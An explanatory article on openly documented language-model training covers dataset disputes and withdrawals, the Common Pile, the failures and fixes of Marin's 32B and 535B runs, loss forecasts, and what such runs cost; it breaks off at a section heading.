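Journalists could do this because EleutherAI had published the text. An author who suspects that a company used a pirated book usually has to sue to find out if the company does not publish its training data. The developers who disclose the most are therefore the easiest to accuse, which discourages disclosure. According to EleutherAI, the lawsuits have made companies much more secretive without meaningfully changing where they get their data. EleutherAI is an interested party, but researchers at some companies told it that lawsuits were why they could not release their work on data.

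In 2022, LAION published LAION-5B, a list of 5.85 billion web addresses of images, each with a caption. Stability AI's image generator, Stable Diffusion, was trained on parts of it. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that 3,226 entries were suspected links to child sexual abuse images. Thiel had compared digital fingerprints of the images with databases of known material, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 cases. LAION took the dataset offline.

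About one entry in 1.8 million was suspect, so looking through a sample would probably have missed the problem. To check the whole dataset, LAION needed fingerprint lists from child-protection organisations, which restrict access to them. With those lists, it completed the check, removed 2,236 links and released the rest in August 2024 as Re-LAION-5B. It also invited people who held the old version to compare it with the new one and delete the entries that had been removed.

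Outsiders also found a fault in the data for Soofi S, though a far less serious one. The team had published a set of paraphrased benchmark questions that it used in the later part of pretraining. The set was supposed to contain only questions that the benchmarks' makers had set aside for training. Shortly after the release, people looking through it recognised items from GPQA, a test of graduate-level science that has no training questions. GPQA's makers had published the whole test as a single file with the default label "train", and the team's software relied on that label.

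Droste and colleagues had tracked the model's GPQA score during training and noticed nothing unusual. The score rose gradually from 32.3 to 43.4, much like the model's scores on other tests. A check for 13-word matches, like the one Marin uses, might also have missed the leak, because the questions were paraphrases and half of them were in German. The team withdrew its GPQA results, corrected the dataset and disclosed that three other benchmarks had leaked in the same way.

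### Why a withdrawal does not undo a release

Deleting a dataset from a website does not remove the copies that other people have downloaded or the new datasets they have made from them. Kandpal and colleagues trained a comparison model on the Pile for their 2025 paper, well after the takedown. Re-LAION-5B helps people who want to clean up an old copy of LAION-5B, but LAION cannot make them do it.

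Trained models are harder to correct than datasets. A developer cannot remove a book from a model by deleting one part, because each training step adjusts parameters throughout the model and no document is stored separately. Methods for removing the influence of particular material exist, but they are imperfect, and the only sure remedy is to train the model again without that material.

A developer that has kept its checkpoints and the order of its data can sometimes avoid retraining from scratch by going back to the last checkpoint before the material first appeared and continuing without it. This would work well for a single document that appeared near the end of training. It would hardly help with Books3, which made up about 12% of the Pile, because developers shuffle their corpora and some of it would have appeared almost immediately. The remedies that Droste and colleagues list for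 the GPQA leak do not include retraining Soofi S.

Marin has a partial way to keep withdrawn data out of future models. Datakit fetches each dataset Marin uses from its original publisher, rather than from a copy republished by Marin, so anything the publisher removes will be missing from the next corpus that anyone builds with Datakit. One of Marin's sources is Stack v3, Hugging Face's collection of program code, which shrinks slightly whenever programmers ask to have their code removed.

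After a publisher removes part of a corpus, nobody can rebuild the original exactly, so a builder cannot fully honour removal requests and also keep the corpus fixed. Held accepts this openly, and it is hard to see an alternative. Mozilla and EleutherAI convened 30 dataset builders and researchers in June 2024. Reproducibility and the question of how people can withdraw consent both came up in almost every discussion.

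### Text that owners have agreed to share

Builders can avoid many of these disputes by using only text that its owners have agreed to share. EleutherAI and its partners spent two years collecting such text for the Common Pile, which they released in June 2025. It contains 8 terabytes of text from 30 sources, including US government documents, old books, program code and research papers. All of it is meant to be in the public domain or under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it for any purpose.

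Checking the licences took a lot of manual effort, because people often repost others' work under licences they had no right to grant. Kandpal and colleagues rejected an existing collection of YouTube transcripts for this reason. They picked more than 2,000 channels by hand and transcribed 1.1 million videos themselves. For web text, they searched 52 Common Crawl snapshots for pages with a Creative Commons notice, then checked the thousand largest sites one by one, since a notice may apply only to one picture on the page.

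A licence on a dataset does not cover the documents in it. Dolma and FineWeb both have permissive licences, but these apply to the compilation. Whoever wrote each web page keeps the copyright in it, and someone who downloads the dataset under its licence has not received that person's permission.

To test the corpus, Kandpal and colleagues trained two models with 7 billion parameters each, Comma v0.1-1T on 1 trillion tokens and Comma v0.1-2T on 2 trillion. They compared each mainly with models of the same size trained on the same number of tokens of unlicensed text, and therefore with about the same compute. The 1-trillion-token model beat models such as the first Llama on more than half of the benchmarks and was far better at programming. It did worse on HellaSwag and PIQA, which test everyday common sense. The 2-trillion-token model was competitive with Llama 2 and an early OLMo.

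Even at equal compute, this comparison reflects more than the text, because the rivals came out in 2023 and 2024 and Comma benefited from some newer methods of filtering and mixing. In a smaller experiment in the same paper, which controls for more of these differences, the researchers trained 1.7-billion-parameter models in the same way on 28 billion tokens from each of several corpora. The Common Pile beat three other collections of openly licensed text on every benchmark, and it beat the original Pile on all but two. FineWeb, which is unlicensed web text with up-to-date filtering, came first on most benchmarks. The Common Pile did best on MMLU and ARC, which test academic and school knowledge.

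EleutherAI concludes that the common belief that unlicensed text drives performance is unjustified. It attributes FineWeb's lead to the much larger pool of text behind it, which allowed Hugging Face to filter more strictly. That explanation is plausible, but it undermines much of the conclusion. If developers need a huge pool to filter strictly, and most of the web is unlicensed, then unlicensed text does give them an advantage, even if its individual pages are no better than openly licensed ones.

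Supply is also the main obstacle to larger models. For the 2-trillion-token run, the team trained on the 1-trillion-token mix twice, with up to 16 passes over some sources. Kandpal and colleagues say that a mix designed for the longer run would probably have done better. Qwen3 8B, which was trained on 36 trillion tokens, did better on most of the benchmarks they ran. The Comma models show that openly licensed text was enough to match small models from 2023, but a developer who wanted 20 trillion tokens of it today would still have to find most of them.

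## The public record of a run, including its failures

A published corpus shows the final data a team trained on, but not the mixtures it rejected, the settings that made training unstable or the reasons for changes partway through. Most developers keep that history private or give it a few lines in a technical report. Marin publishes it as the work proceeds, and the history of its 32-billion-parameter model from 2025 includes a point when the run had nearly failed.

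### What goes into the record

Marin's routine comes from open-source software. Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, describes the steps. Whoever wants to run an experiment first opens an issue, a public discussion page on the code-sharing site GitHub, and states the aim and hypothesis. The exact settings go into a pull request, a proposed code change that others can read and criticise before the team accepts it. Once the run starts, the web service Weights & Biases plots the loss and other measurements live. The team posts results and changes of plan in the issue, so it also serves as a decision log. After some of the large runs, the team has written a retrospective explaining what happened.

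Anyone trying to learn from a training run needs several kinds of record. The live plots show that the loss jumped at a certain step, but not how the engineers interpreted it. A retrospective explains the jump with hindsight, but its writer may be wrong or may have forgotten other explanations that seemed likely at the time. Other people can check the explanation against the log and the code.

Most of the experiments are small. Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* lists dozens of them, many with a one-line conclusion, and several are negative. The team tried versions of Wikipedia, scientific papers and Stack Exchange that kept headings and other formatting, and none brought a major improvement over the control. It also decided that a known method for carrying settings over from small models to large ones was not worth the trouble compared with its own rule of thumb. Researchers seldom write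 papers about results like these, so other teams repeat the experiments.

One line often gives too little information, though. An entry on the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters, concludes that a "cosine" schedule works best. But for its 32B run, Marin chose a schedule that holds the rate flat for a long stretch before lowering it, presumably because a cosine schedule requires a developer to fix the length of a run in advance, and Marin did not know how long it would have its borrowed chips.

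The record also lacks some early work. The index covers only experiments that got as far as a run or a report. According to a note accompanying the public logs for *Pre-training under infinite compute*, a study of how to train when text is scarce, the researchers did many runs at a much smaller scale to build intuition before confirming their ideas in Marin.

Others did this before Marin. BigScience published its training logs live while training BLOOM in 2022 and, according to Huxiu, also kept a running account of breakdowns and repairs. In the same year, Meta released the logbook of its 175-billion-parameter model OPT-175B after training had ended, including the engineers' notes on crashed machines and restarts. Each of those records covered a single large run, while Marin works this way by default, even on experiments that outsiders would otherwise never have heard of.

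### How the 32B run nearly failed

Marin had trained an 8-billion-parameter model first. In its retrospective on that model, the team acknowledged that it had not planned the phases of the run in advance, but had decided on them as deadlines and available data changed. The team came to call this the "Tootsie Roll" process, which meant starting early, measuring a lot, and changing the run as evidence came in. The 8B model turned out well, so the team scaled up the recipe for the 32B model with few changes. It copied the 32B model's dimensions from Ai2's OLMo 2 32B.

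According to Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025), by June the Marin 32B team had one full-time research engineer, plus some PhD students who helped when their dissertations allowed. The run began on spare chips that Google could reclaim at any time, and moved to an older reserved machine at about step 21,000. In *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, Hall (2026) recalls that the team more or less guessed the settings and started.

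Each step processed about 33 million tokens. For roughly 70,000 steps the loss fell as expected, but with many more spikes than in the 8B run. A loss spike is a sudden jump in prediction error, usually after an adjustment that was too large. If the model recovers within a few steps, the spike does little harm. Otherwise, the model can lose much of what it has learned. The plots were public, so people commented. Some told the team the run was doomed, while others found the spikes acceptable.

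The team's fixes involved two quantities in each training step, the gradient and the update. The gradient is how steeply the loss changes with each parameter. An algorithm called the optimizer uses it to calculate the update, which is the change made to the parameters. Marin's optimizer, AdamW, does this using running averages of recent gradients, which it stores as its state.

The team noticed that an unusually large gradient often came just before a spike, and an unusually large update came before that. It therefore tried to shrink or discard the outliers. Marin's retrospective on the run gives the full sequence:

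| Step | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 56,400 | Cut the maximum size of the gradient from 1.0 to 0.2 | Spikes continued |
| 72,200 | Shrink any update more than two standard deviations above the recent average | Spikes continued, though perhaps less severe |
| By 80,000 | Skip such updates altogether | Spikes continued |
| Restart from 80,000 | Rebuild the optimizer's state from the last good checkpoint | Stable for a few thousand steps, then spikes again |
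| Restart from 80,000 | Replace AdamW with another optimizer, Muon | Spikes came slightly later, then the loss kept rising |
| Restart from 80,000 | Add QK-Norm to the architecture | Spikes stopped |

The team also accidentally switched off the limit on large updates from about step 74,000 to step 80,000, which may have made the instability worse.

QK-Norm changes attention, the part of the model that relates tokens to each other. For each token, the model calculates a list of numbers called a query, *q*, and for each earlier token another list called a key, *k*. The score for a pair is

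*q* · *k* / √*d*

where *d* is the length of the lists. The higher the score, the more the earlier token influences the later one. If the queries and keys grow during training, the scores become extreme, and a small adjustment to the parameters can then change the model's predictions a great deal. QK-Norm rescales every query and key to a standard size before the model compares them.

Marin switched to the architecture of Alibaba's Qwen3 32B, which differed from Marin's previous one only by including QK-Norm, and loaded its own parameters from step 80,000 rather than Alibaba's trained weights. The loss rose at first because the attention layers had to adapt, but it recovered within about 10 billion tokens, or some 300 steps. The team also raised the learning rate from zero again over the first 1,000 steps. That alone can hardly explain why the loss did not spike in the next 80,000 steps,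 so QK-Norm very probably stopped the spikes.

Luca Soldaini, an Olmo researcher at Ai2, suggested skipping bad updates, and Marin modelled its version on the one in Ai2's code. This did not solve the problem. Marin solved it by using QK-Norm, following earlier reports from the Olmo team, Google DeepMind and others that it protects large models against loss spikes.

Marin could have acted on those reports before it started. The retrospective attributes the decision to leave out QK-Norm to "hubris", because the 8B run and a 70B trial had both been stable without it. But the decision was more reasonable than that word suggests. Meta had apparently trained much larger Llama 3 models without QK-Norm, and Marin still thinks it may be unnecessary if the other settings are right. The run shows that QK-Norm rescued this model, but not that every model of its size needs it.

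### The contaminated test and the bad shuffle

At step 160,000 the team began the cooldown, a phase towards the end of training when the learning rate falls and developers usually add better data. The team replaced 30% of the data mix with scientific papers, mathematics and other selected text. The resulting model did well on most tests but scored about 22 points below the weakest rival on GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths word problems.

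The cause was contamination. A mathematics collection in Dolmino, Ai2's midtraining dataset, contained a file of GSM8K test questions. Marin had changed its software to drop that file, but the run used an older copy of the data that was still on the cluster. Training on test questions normally raises a score, but here it lowered the score because Ai2's copies lacked the tags that the standard version puts around each calculation. The model had seen the questions so often without tags that it gave the tagged versions a very low probability. Its score looked normal when the questions were formatted differently.

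The published diagnosis is useful because a developer who checks for contamination by looking for suspiciously high scores would have missed this case. Marin has since added checks, and Datakit now uses 13-word matching to look for such leaks.

The second fault was in the order of the data. Near step 190,000, the loss on training text shifted to a new level and stayed there, while the loss on validation text did not change. If the model had become unstable, both would have changed. The team concluded that the model was now training on a different kind of text, although nobody had changed the data mix.

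Storing a random order for billions of passages takes space, so Marin's software calculated it with a formula. The passage at position *x* in the training order was number

*p*(*x*) = (*ax* + *b*) mod *N*

where *N* is the number of passages and "mod" means the remainder after dividing by *N*. As long as *a* and *N* have no common factor, every passage comes up exactly once. With *N* = 10, *a* = 3 and *b* = 0, the order is 0, 3, 6, 9, 2, 5, 8, 1, 4, 7. With *a* = 1 it is just 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, which is no shuffle at all. In a large dataset, a step that is very small or very large compared with *N* has much the same effect, because neighbouring passages often come from the same source. The model then sees long runs of similar text.

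The Marin team went back to step 160,000 and repeated the cooldown with a Feistel shuffle, which scrambles the digits of each position number over several rounds so that the order looks random but still includes every passage once. The team also replaced the Dolmino mathematics data with another collection and, partway through the cooldown, added some Python code from the Common Pile. The GSM8K score rose from 54.7 to 69.1, and the score on HumanEval, a programming test, rose from 29.3 to 42.7. Because the team changed several things together, nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the shuffle and how much from the new data.

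The data faults wasted far more computing than the spikes, though the spikes got more attention. The diagnostic restarts at step 80,000 used about 20 billion tokens. The team also threw away the entire first cooldown of 1.07 trillion tokens, roughly fifty times as much. By the usual rule, that cooldown took about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, more than twice the entire training of the largest Olmicro model. A short technical report would be more likely to leave out a leftover file and a weak shuffling formula than a collapsing run, because they are less dramatic.

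Marin released the final model with its code under the Apache 2.0 licence. The model averaged 65.2 on 19 tests, two points above OLMo 2 32B and almost level with Google's Gemma 3 27B. It beat Gemma on 9 of the 19 tests according to the retrospective, and on 24 of 42 according to Google's article.

### Forecasts published in advance

When people argued about the spikes in the 32B run, nobody had a firm idea of how a healthy run of that size should look. Marin's later work was largely an attempt to find out beforehand. The usual method is to train a series of small models, plot their loss against the compute used, and fit a curve such as

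*L* = *E* + *A* / *C*^α

where *L* is the loss, *C* is the compute, and *E*, *A* and α are constants that the small runs determine. *E* is the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute. Extending the curve to the right gives a forecast for the large run.

Marin's main set of such models is called Delphi. Hall says it includes models trained with up to 10²³ FLOP, and that its curves predict the performance of models 300 times larger to within 0.2%. According to Marin's *About Delphi*, the team released all the checkpoints and the software that rebuilds the training mix from public sources. It also released the numbers behind every graph, each linked to the log of the run it came from, so anyone who doubts the curve can fit a different one to the same points.

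A developer who publishes a forecast only after a run can choose the curve that happened to fit, or say nothing about the runs that missed. Marin therefore preregisters its runs by posting the predicted loss before training starts. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) gives a forecast of 2.252 for a mixture of experts with 129 billion parameters, of which 16 billion are active for each token. A loss of 2.252 is equivalent to giving the right token a probability of about 10.5% on (geometric) average. The actual loss was slightly lower. A second model, Snowball, with 67 billion parameters and 2 billion active, was also within 1% of its forecast, and neither run had a loss spike.

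Landing within 1% of a forecast loss is less impressive than it sounds, because loss falls slowly as compute grows and a small difference in loss can correspond to a large difference in compute. Suppose that loss is proportional to *C* to the power −0.05, where *C* is compute. Ten times as much compute then lowers the loss by only 11%, and a run that finishes 1% above its forecast has done as badly as if it had used 18% less compute. On the same assumption, Delphi's error of 0.2% corresponds to about 4% of compute. Forecasts that accurate would be a sensitive test of whether a run is healthy, but a forecast with a tolerance of 1% could miss a substantial fault.

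### The 535-billion-parameter run

In August 2026, Marin began training Marin 535B-A23B, the mixture of experts with 23 billion active parameters. Despite its size, it needed only about twice the compute of the 32B run. Dial (2026), who led the design, explains in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* that the team received 768 Nvidia GB200 GPUs on July 15 and wanted the best model it could make by December. That left about 25 days for preparation, 80 for training and 15 in reserve. Dial put a high value on avoiding an outright failure because this was Marin's first run on such a scale.

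The team first trained a "ladder" of four small models. The smallest had 1.6 billion parameters, 61 million of them active, and the largest had 27.7 billion, with about 1.2 billion active. Huxiu reports that together they used about 1% of the compute of the final run. The ladder gave the expected loss at each stage of training, so the team could notice within days if the large model fell behind. It also showed which odd behaviour was harmless. In some of the small models, the size of the gradient rose for the first 40% of training, then fell as the learning rate came down. An engineer who saw the same pattern in the large run would know to leave it alone, whereas nobody could tell whether the spikes in the 32B run were safe to ignore.

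Small runs also replaced the guesswork about settings. Dial gives a fitted formula for one of the learning rates:

learning rate = 0.0876 × *T*^−0.346 × *h*^−0.345 × √*B*

where *T* is the number of tokens in the run, *h* is the width of the model and *B* is the number of tokens in each step. Doubling the length of a run, for example, lowers the best learning rate by about a fifth.

A ladder can only reveal problems that also occur in small models. To find others, the team used the new hardware as much as it could in the month before launch and looked through many plots by eye. Dial describes three faults that turned up:

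- In about one run in ten, roughly once every 10,000 steps, the parameters of the output layer suddenly shrank. The cause was an arithmetic error in a calculation split across GPUs. The full run had about 390,000 steps, so it could have hit this fault dozens of times.
- A technique that holds groups of parameters at a fixed overall size seemed to work for the layer that reads in tokens. When the team raised the learning rate by a fifth, the largest gradient spikes went from about 6 times the typical size to about 60 times. It stopped using the technique for that layer.
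- Long runs without a penalty called z-loss eventually broke down, so the team kept the penalty.

Z-loss helps keep a model's raw scores from growing too large. The model gives each possible next token a score *s*, and the token's probability is e^*s* divided by *Z*, the sum of e^*s* over all tokens. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so under the ordinary loss the scores can drift upwards until the arithmetic fails. Z-loss adds a small term to the loss, here 0.0001 × (ln *Z*)², which grows as the scores drift upwards.

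The team also wrote a contingency plan. If hardware faults or slow progress appeared in the first quarter of the run, it could cut the number of tokens and adjust the learning rate and data mix to suit the shorter run. In early September, Hall wrote that training was going "almost boringly well". Machines failed from time to time, but the software restarted the run automatically, and the team had not set up an alarm for the engineers on call.

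Pretraining ended on November 5, nearly four weeks before the announced date of December 1. Dial has published the complete loss curve, with marks where the team changed the data mix, replaced the code that moves tokens between GPUs, or lengthened the passages the model reads.

Before the run, Marin posted a forecast of the final score on Paloma, an Ai2 benchmark that measures how well a model predicts text from many sources. It is unclear whether the finished model beat that forecast. As of early December, Marin did not appear to have released the weights, and post-training was still to come.

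Even a good score would be hard to interpret. Open Athena called the forecast a lower bound on performance, since the team intended to keep improving the run after it began. The model could still fall short of the forecast, but beating it would not show that the curve was accurate, because the mid-run improvements may have made up for an error. Paloma's test text stays fixed, whereas training loss would have been a poor measure after the changes to the data, since code, for example, is easier to predict than prose. But even a correct forecast on Paloma would not show how good the model is at mathematics or at working as an agent, which depends heavily on post-training.

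### The family tree of Snowball

Post-training is harder to document than pretraining because a team usually makes many versions of a model, drops most of them and combines others. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) compares the process to a hedge maze. Marin published a map of more than 100 post-trained versions of Snowball, the smaller mixture-of-experts model, and linked each version to its data, code, experiments and design decisions.

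Snowball v0.1, which the team released on October 29, 2026, descends through 14 of these models and 15 links. If every model had a single parent, 14 models would need only 13 links. The two extra links presumably come from merging, which combines the parameters of two or more models into one. The other steps were supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and a form of preference training.

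More than 80 of the versions on the map are not ancestors of the released model. They were probably a mix of dead ends and side projects, which most developers would never have mentioned. Feuer reports that each generation was better overall than the last, although most versions got worse on at least one benchmark. Because the map includes these drops, someone who tries a similar step and sees one score fall can look up whether the same thing happened to Marin and whether it mattered in the end.

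Reading such a record takes effort. When v0.1 came out, the information was on GitHub and in the project's Discord chat, and the team promised a full technical report for November. It also took a long time for outsiders to do more than watch and advise. According to Feuer, Snowball was the first Marin model to receive substantial contributions from researchers outside Open Athena and Stanford. Two were at Berkeley and one was at a supercomputing centre in Jülich, Germany. Three is few for a project that had been working in public for well over a year, though Marin had previously done little post-training, which needs less hardware than pretraining and is easier for outsiders to join.

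### How far the lessons carry

The Marin team applied lessons from one run to the next. During the 8B run, it found that the raw scores grew out of control late in training and that z-loss stopped this, so it used z-loss from the start of the 32B run and tested it again for the 535B model, which also has QK-Norm. But many of the same people worked on these runs and would have remembered the failures anyway, so the examples do not show that the lessons carried over because they were written down.

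The 32B run is better evidence of what outsiders gain, because this time Marin was the outsider, learning from other teams' reports. Other teams had already reported the benefits of QK-Norm, and the Olmo researchers, among others, had warned about poor shuffling. Marin still ran into both problems, because its own smaller runs had gone well. But once the run was in trouble, the team knew from the same reports where to look, and it found the fix after only two failed restarts. A published failure may therefore be more useful for diagnosing a problem than for preventing it.

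A negative result can also mislead. Someone who read only that the Muon optimizer had failed to rescue the 32B run might have ruled it out. To save time, Marin had kept a learning-rate schedule designed for a different optimizer, and it wrote that Muon probably needed more tuning. A year later, Marin trained most of the 535B model's parameters with a variant of Muon. The entry is valuable because the team described the conditions of the failure, which a one-line summary would have left out.

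Lessons about hardware carry over least well. Wojdyla (2026) explains in *Expert parallelism at hero scale* that Marin first planned a 360-billion-parameter model because that was the largest it could fit on a single rack of GPUs with its original method. The links between GPUs in one rack are 18 times as fast as those between racks, so splitting a model across racks in the same way would have slowed training badly. The team reached 535 billion parameters by leaving each expert on its own GPU and sending the tokens to it.

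With that method, each expert can take only so many tokens at once, and any excess skips it. In earlier tests, lengthening the passages from about 4,000 to 65,000 tokens had raised the share that got skipped from about 7% to 40%, so Marin started the run with short passages and kept the share to about 3%. A team with other machines would face different limits. According to Hall, the recipe for the 129-billion-parameter model should in theory have trained 6.7 times as efficiently as the Delphi recipe, but on Google's older chips the gain was 3.6 times.

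Some of what the team knew never reached the record. The 32B retrospective thanks six people by name for advice on the loss spikes, and also "many people privately", whose advice nobody else can read. Hall writes in his launch note that he missed the weeks before the launch because of a family holiday and then a fever, and that the other staff managed without him. This suggests the project no longer depended on what one person knew. But he also writes that without Dial the loss curves would not have been as smooth or as good.

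Dial's own account sets out such judgements more fully than most. He writes that every week before the launch, the team asked whether another week of tuning would give a better model by December than starting at once. The answer depended on how much faster the engineers thought they could make the code, before the launch and during the run. Another developer can ask the same question, but would have to make that estimate for its own engineers and machines.

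## What publication saves the next developer

Marin received the chips for its 535-billion-parameter run as a gift. A developer training a similar model would normally have to pay for chips, and would also need text, written know-how, experienced people and, after pretraining, tasks for reinforcement learning. Open projects have made the text nearly free and much of the know-how easy to look up. They have done less to replace experience or supply good tasks. Publication does not provide chips either, although a developer with a better training recipe needs fewer of them.

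### The price of a run like Marin's

The run took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, by the usual rule for estimating training compute. It used 768 GPUs for 80 days, or 1.47 million GPU-hours, so each GPU averaged about 4.7 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. That is roughly a fifth of the chip's peak speed; Wojdyla reports 21.5%.

Each dollar on the hourly rental rate adds about $1.5 million to the cost, and the best evidence for the rate is indirect. Ai2 estimated a cost of $2.75 million for Olmo 3 Think, which took less than half as much compute as Marin's run. That scales to $6.2 million for Marin. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining*, from the AI coding start-up Magic, puts a run with about five times GPT-3's compute at roughly $4 million on Nvidia's GB200 chips, the type Marin used. That scales to $6.3 million. Both figures work out at a little over $4 per GPU-hour for Marin. The close match is partly luck,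 since the teams did not use their chips equally well, but $4 is a reasonable rate for a rough budget.

| Item | Basis | Cost | Could a successor with the full record skip it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final pretraining run | 80 days on 768 GPUs | $5.9 million | No |
| Preparation on the cluster | 25 days | $1.8 million | Much of it, on the same hardware |
| Time held in reserve | 15 days | $1.1 million | Perhaps some |
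| Three earlier large runs | About 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP | $0.8 million | Yes |
| Staff | Ten people for a year | $4.0 million | Some |
| Total | | $13.6 million | |

The staff figure assumes $400,000 per person, including overheads. The earlier runs are the largest Delphi model, the 129-billion-parameter mixture of experts, and Snowball. All are priced at Ai2's cost per FLOP. The table leaves out storage and post-training, and post-training could add a lot.

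Arcee, an American start-up, is a useful comparison because it paid for everything itself. Its open-weights model Trinity Large has 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active, and was trained on 17 trillion tokens. In a passage that Interconnects quotes, the company puts the total cost of making four models in six months at $20 million, including compute, salaries, data, storage and operations.

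Trinity Large took about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, roughly half as much as Marin's model. But it used slightly more GPU-hours: pretraining occupied 2,048 Nvidia B300 chips for 33 days, or about 1.6 million GPU-hours. At $4 an hour, that comes to about $6.5 million, a third of the total cost. The rest was spent on work other than the final run.

Some of that went to testing the data pipeline, architecture, recipe and infrastructure for the large model, which the two smaller Trinity models helped with, according to *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026). Lucas Atkins, Arcee's chief technology officer, told Interconnects that one of the smaller models used 512 older GPUs for a little over 30 days and the other used them for about 45 days. Together that is more than 900,000 GPU-hours. Marin's four-model ladder took about 1% of the compute of its final run, and that 1% would cost about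 $60,000. The comparison is a little unfair to Arcee because it released the smaller models as products and Marin had already done three earlier runs.

Leading companies do not publish what they spend on a single run, so their costs are harder to estimate. Magic estimates that matching its $4 million run with the recipe of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese open-weights model, would cost more than $100 million. Magic is advertising its own efficiency, so its estimate is weak evidence of what any company actually spends. At Marin's price, $100 million would buy about 16 times the compute of the 535B run. Open Athena says that Marin's new scale is approaching the frontier, and that the compute needed to reach it is beyond most academic and nonprofit groups and even most commercial labs.

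### What a successor could skip

A developer with Marin's full record could start from the list of datasets, the processing code and the results of the thousand small data-mixing runs. It could reuse the learning-rate formula and avoid the arithmetic error in the output layer. It would also have a training system that already runs on Nvidia's chips. According to Hall, Marin had to move the entire system from Google's chips in the weeks before launch.

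If the successor skips the three earlier runs, half of the preparation and half of the staff time, it saves $3.7 million, a little over a quarter of the total. Most of the remaining cost is the final run, which it still has to pay for in full.

A quarter may be too low for a newcomer. The table covers only Marin's spending on the way to this model, not the 8B and 32B runs from which the team learned how to train it. Ai2 found that exploratory work made up as much as 82% of a training effort. If that share applied here, the total compute bill would be about $33 million, and the final run would be only 18% of it. A successor that trusted the record enough to skip most of the exploration would save far more than the cost of the final run.

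However, a team with different chips or a different purpose can't assume that Marin's answers hold for it, so it has to repeat some experiments to check. Atkins said that results from Arcee's small-scale data experiments did not always carry over to larger models, so the company had to go through several versions of its dataset. An experienced lab would also save less, because it already knows much of what is in the record.

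### How much a better recipe is worth

A developer saves more by starting with an efficient recipe than by skipping experiments. Marin's 129-billion-parameter mixture of experts had a theoretical speedup of 6.7 over the older Delphi recipe, which uses every parameter on every token. This means the Delphi recipe would need 6.7 times as many operations to reach the same loss. The realised speedup on Google's TPU v4 chips was 3.6.

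The two figures differ because chips spend part of their time waiting. Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful arithmetic, and

realised speedup = theoretical speedup × (new utilisation / old utilisation)

For Marin, the ratio is 3.6 / 6.7, or 0.54, so each chip did only about half as much useful work per second under the new recipe. Running the older recipe at 40% of peak and the newer one at 21.5% would give almost exactly this ratio.

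Mixtures of experts lower utilisation for several reasons. Sending tokens to experts on other chips and returning the results takes time. Some experts get more tokens than others, and the software may pad the smaller batches with blanks. Splitting the work among many experts also turns a few large multiplications into many small ones, which chips handle less efficiently. For the 535B model, Marin used a published design called LatentMoE, which halves the traffic by compressing each token's list of numbers from 6,144 to 3,072 before sending it to the experts.

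If even the smaller figure, a factor of 3.6, held for the 535B run, the older recipe would have needed about $21 million of chip time instead of $5.9 million. In a more direct comparison, Feuer reports that Snowball, before post-training, beat Marin's 32B model with a tenth of the compute on the tests Marin had used to launch that model a year earlier. Some of that gain may come from better data, and Snowball needs more memory because it has twice as many parameters in total. But a developer who copied Marin's recipe in late 2026 would still get far more from the same budget than one who copied the 2025 version.

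Fully open releases account for only part of this saving. Much of Marin's architecture came from papers, some by companies that keep their data private, and Arcee also built its model from published research. Atkins said the team spent about two months choosing an architecture, giving weight to methods that a reputable lab had already used.

The optimizer Muon was one of them. It became popular through the NanoGPT Speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible. Moonshot, a Chinese company, then used Muon to train Kimi, a far larger open-weights model. Lambert, who was interviewing Atkins, called Arcee's choice of Muon risky and said that Ai2 would have wanted serious evidence first. Atkins replied that nobody had published a comparison with the standard optimizer at Kimi's scale, but that Kimi's success gave Arcee enough confidence to use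 it. Arcee still had to do some work itself, because no version of Muon that could run across so many chips was widely available.

The speedrun shows how small published improvements add up. Brunborg (2026), in *N-gram hinted language modeling*, lists the changes behind successive records. About thirty consecutive changes cut the time from 214 seconds to 132, most of them by less than 3% each. Brunborg then cut the record from 39.9 seconds to 6.7 with a single idea, giving the model hints looked up from short sequences of tokens. It is unclear how much that would help a large model. Muon did carry over, but some tricks that help in a contest lasting seconds may be useless in a run lasting months.

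The recipes that would save the most may still be unpublished. Magic claims that its recipe is more than ten times as efficient as those of the best open models, although the advantage varies across the 167 subjects it measured. The company's first attempts to scale up, in late 2024, "kept blowing up in a wide variety of ways". If even half the claimed advantage is real, a good unpublished recipe would save a successor more than skipping all of Marin's experiments would.

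### People and software

With public data and tools, a small team can now do what used to take a large one. Google reports that Marin's 32B base model tied with Ai2's Olmo 3 32B in its share of wins across 42 tests. Olmo was clearly ahead in mathematics and programming. Ai2 had a much larger team, while one person kept the Marin run going for most of the summer.

Marin did not consider this a good way to work. Hall writes that the project had more or less exhausted what one full-time person could do with borrowed machines, and it grew to ten full-time staff after joining Open Athena. It needed to hire them even though its written record was open to everyone. Arcee's case shows that a company can complete a large run without having done one before. But Arcee already had a post-training business, and it worked so closely with DatologyAI, a data company, that Atkins called the partnership almost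 an extension of Arcee's research team.

Experience matters most when the software is not ready. Nous Research's *Field Notes on Scaling MoE Expert Parallelism with DeepEP* describes receiving a cluster of Nvidia's B200 chips before the standard tools fully supported them. The company found this frustrating, and noted that Upstage, the developer of Solar Open, had reported the same problem. Nous kept its own version of TorchTitan, a public training program, because it needed changes faster than the main project could make them. Some of the same features later appeared in the main version, so a team that started a year later did not have to build them.

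Published software can save money once it matures. PyTorch's *MXFP8 Training for MoEs* reports training Meta's Llama 4 Scout 30.2% faster on GB200 chips, with no loss in quality, by doing much of the arithmetic with 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers. The theoretical maximum speedup for that setup was 37%. The PyTorch team also explains how to reproduce the result. On a $5.9 million run, the same speedup would save about $1.4 million.

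Arcee considered 8-bit training for Trinity Large but decided against it. The run already included so many new methods that Atkins did not want another possible cause to check if something went wrong. A more experienced team might have taken that risk.

### Tasks for reinforcement learning

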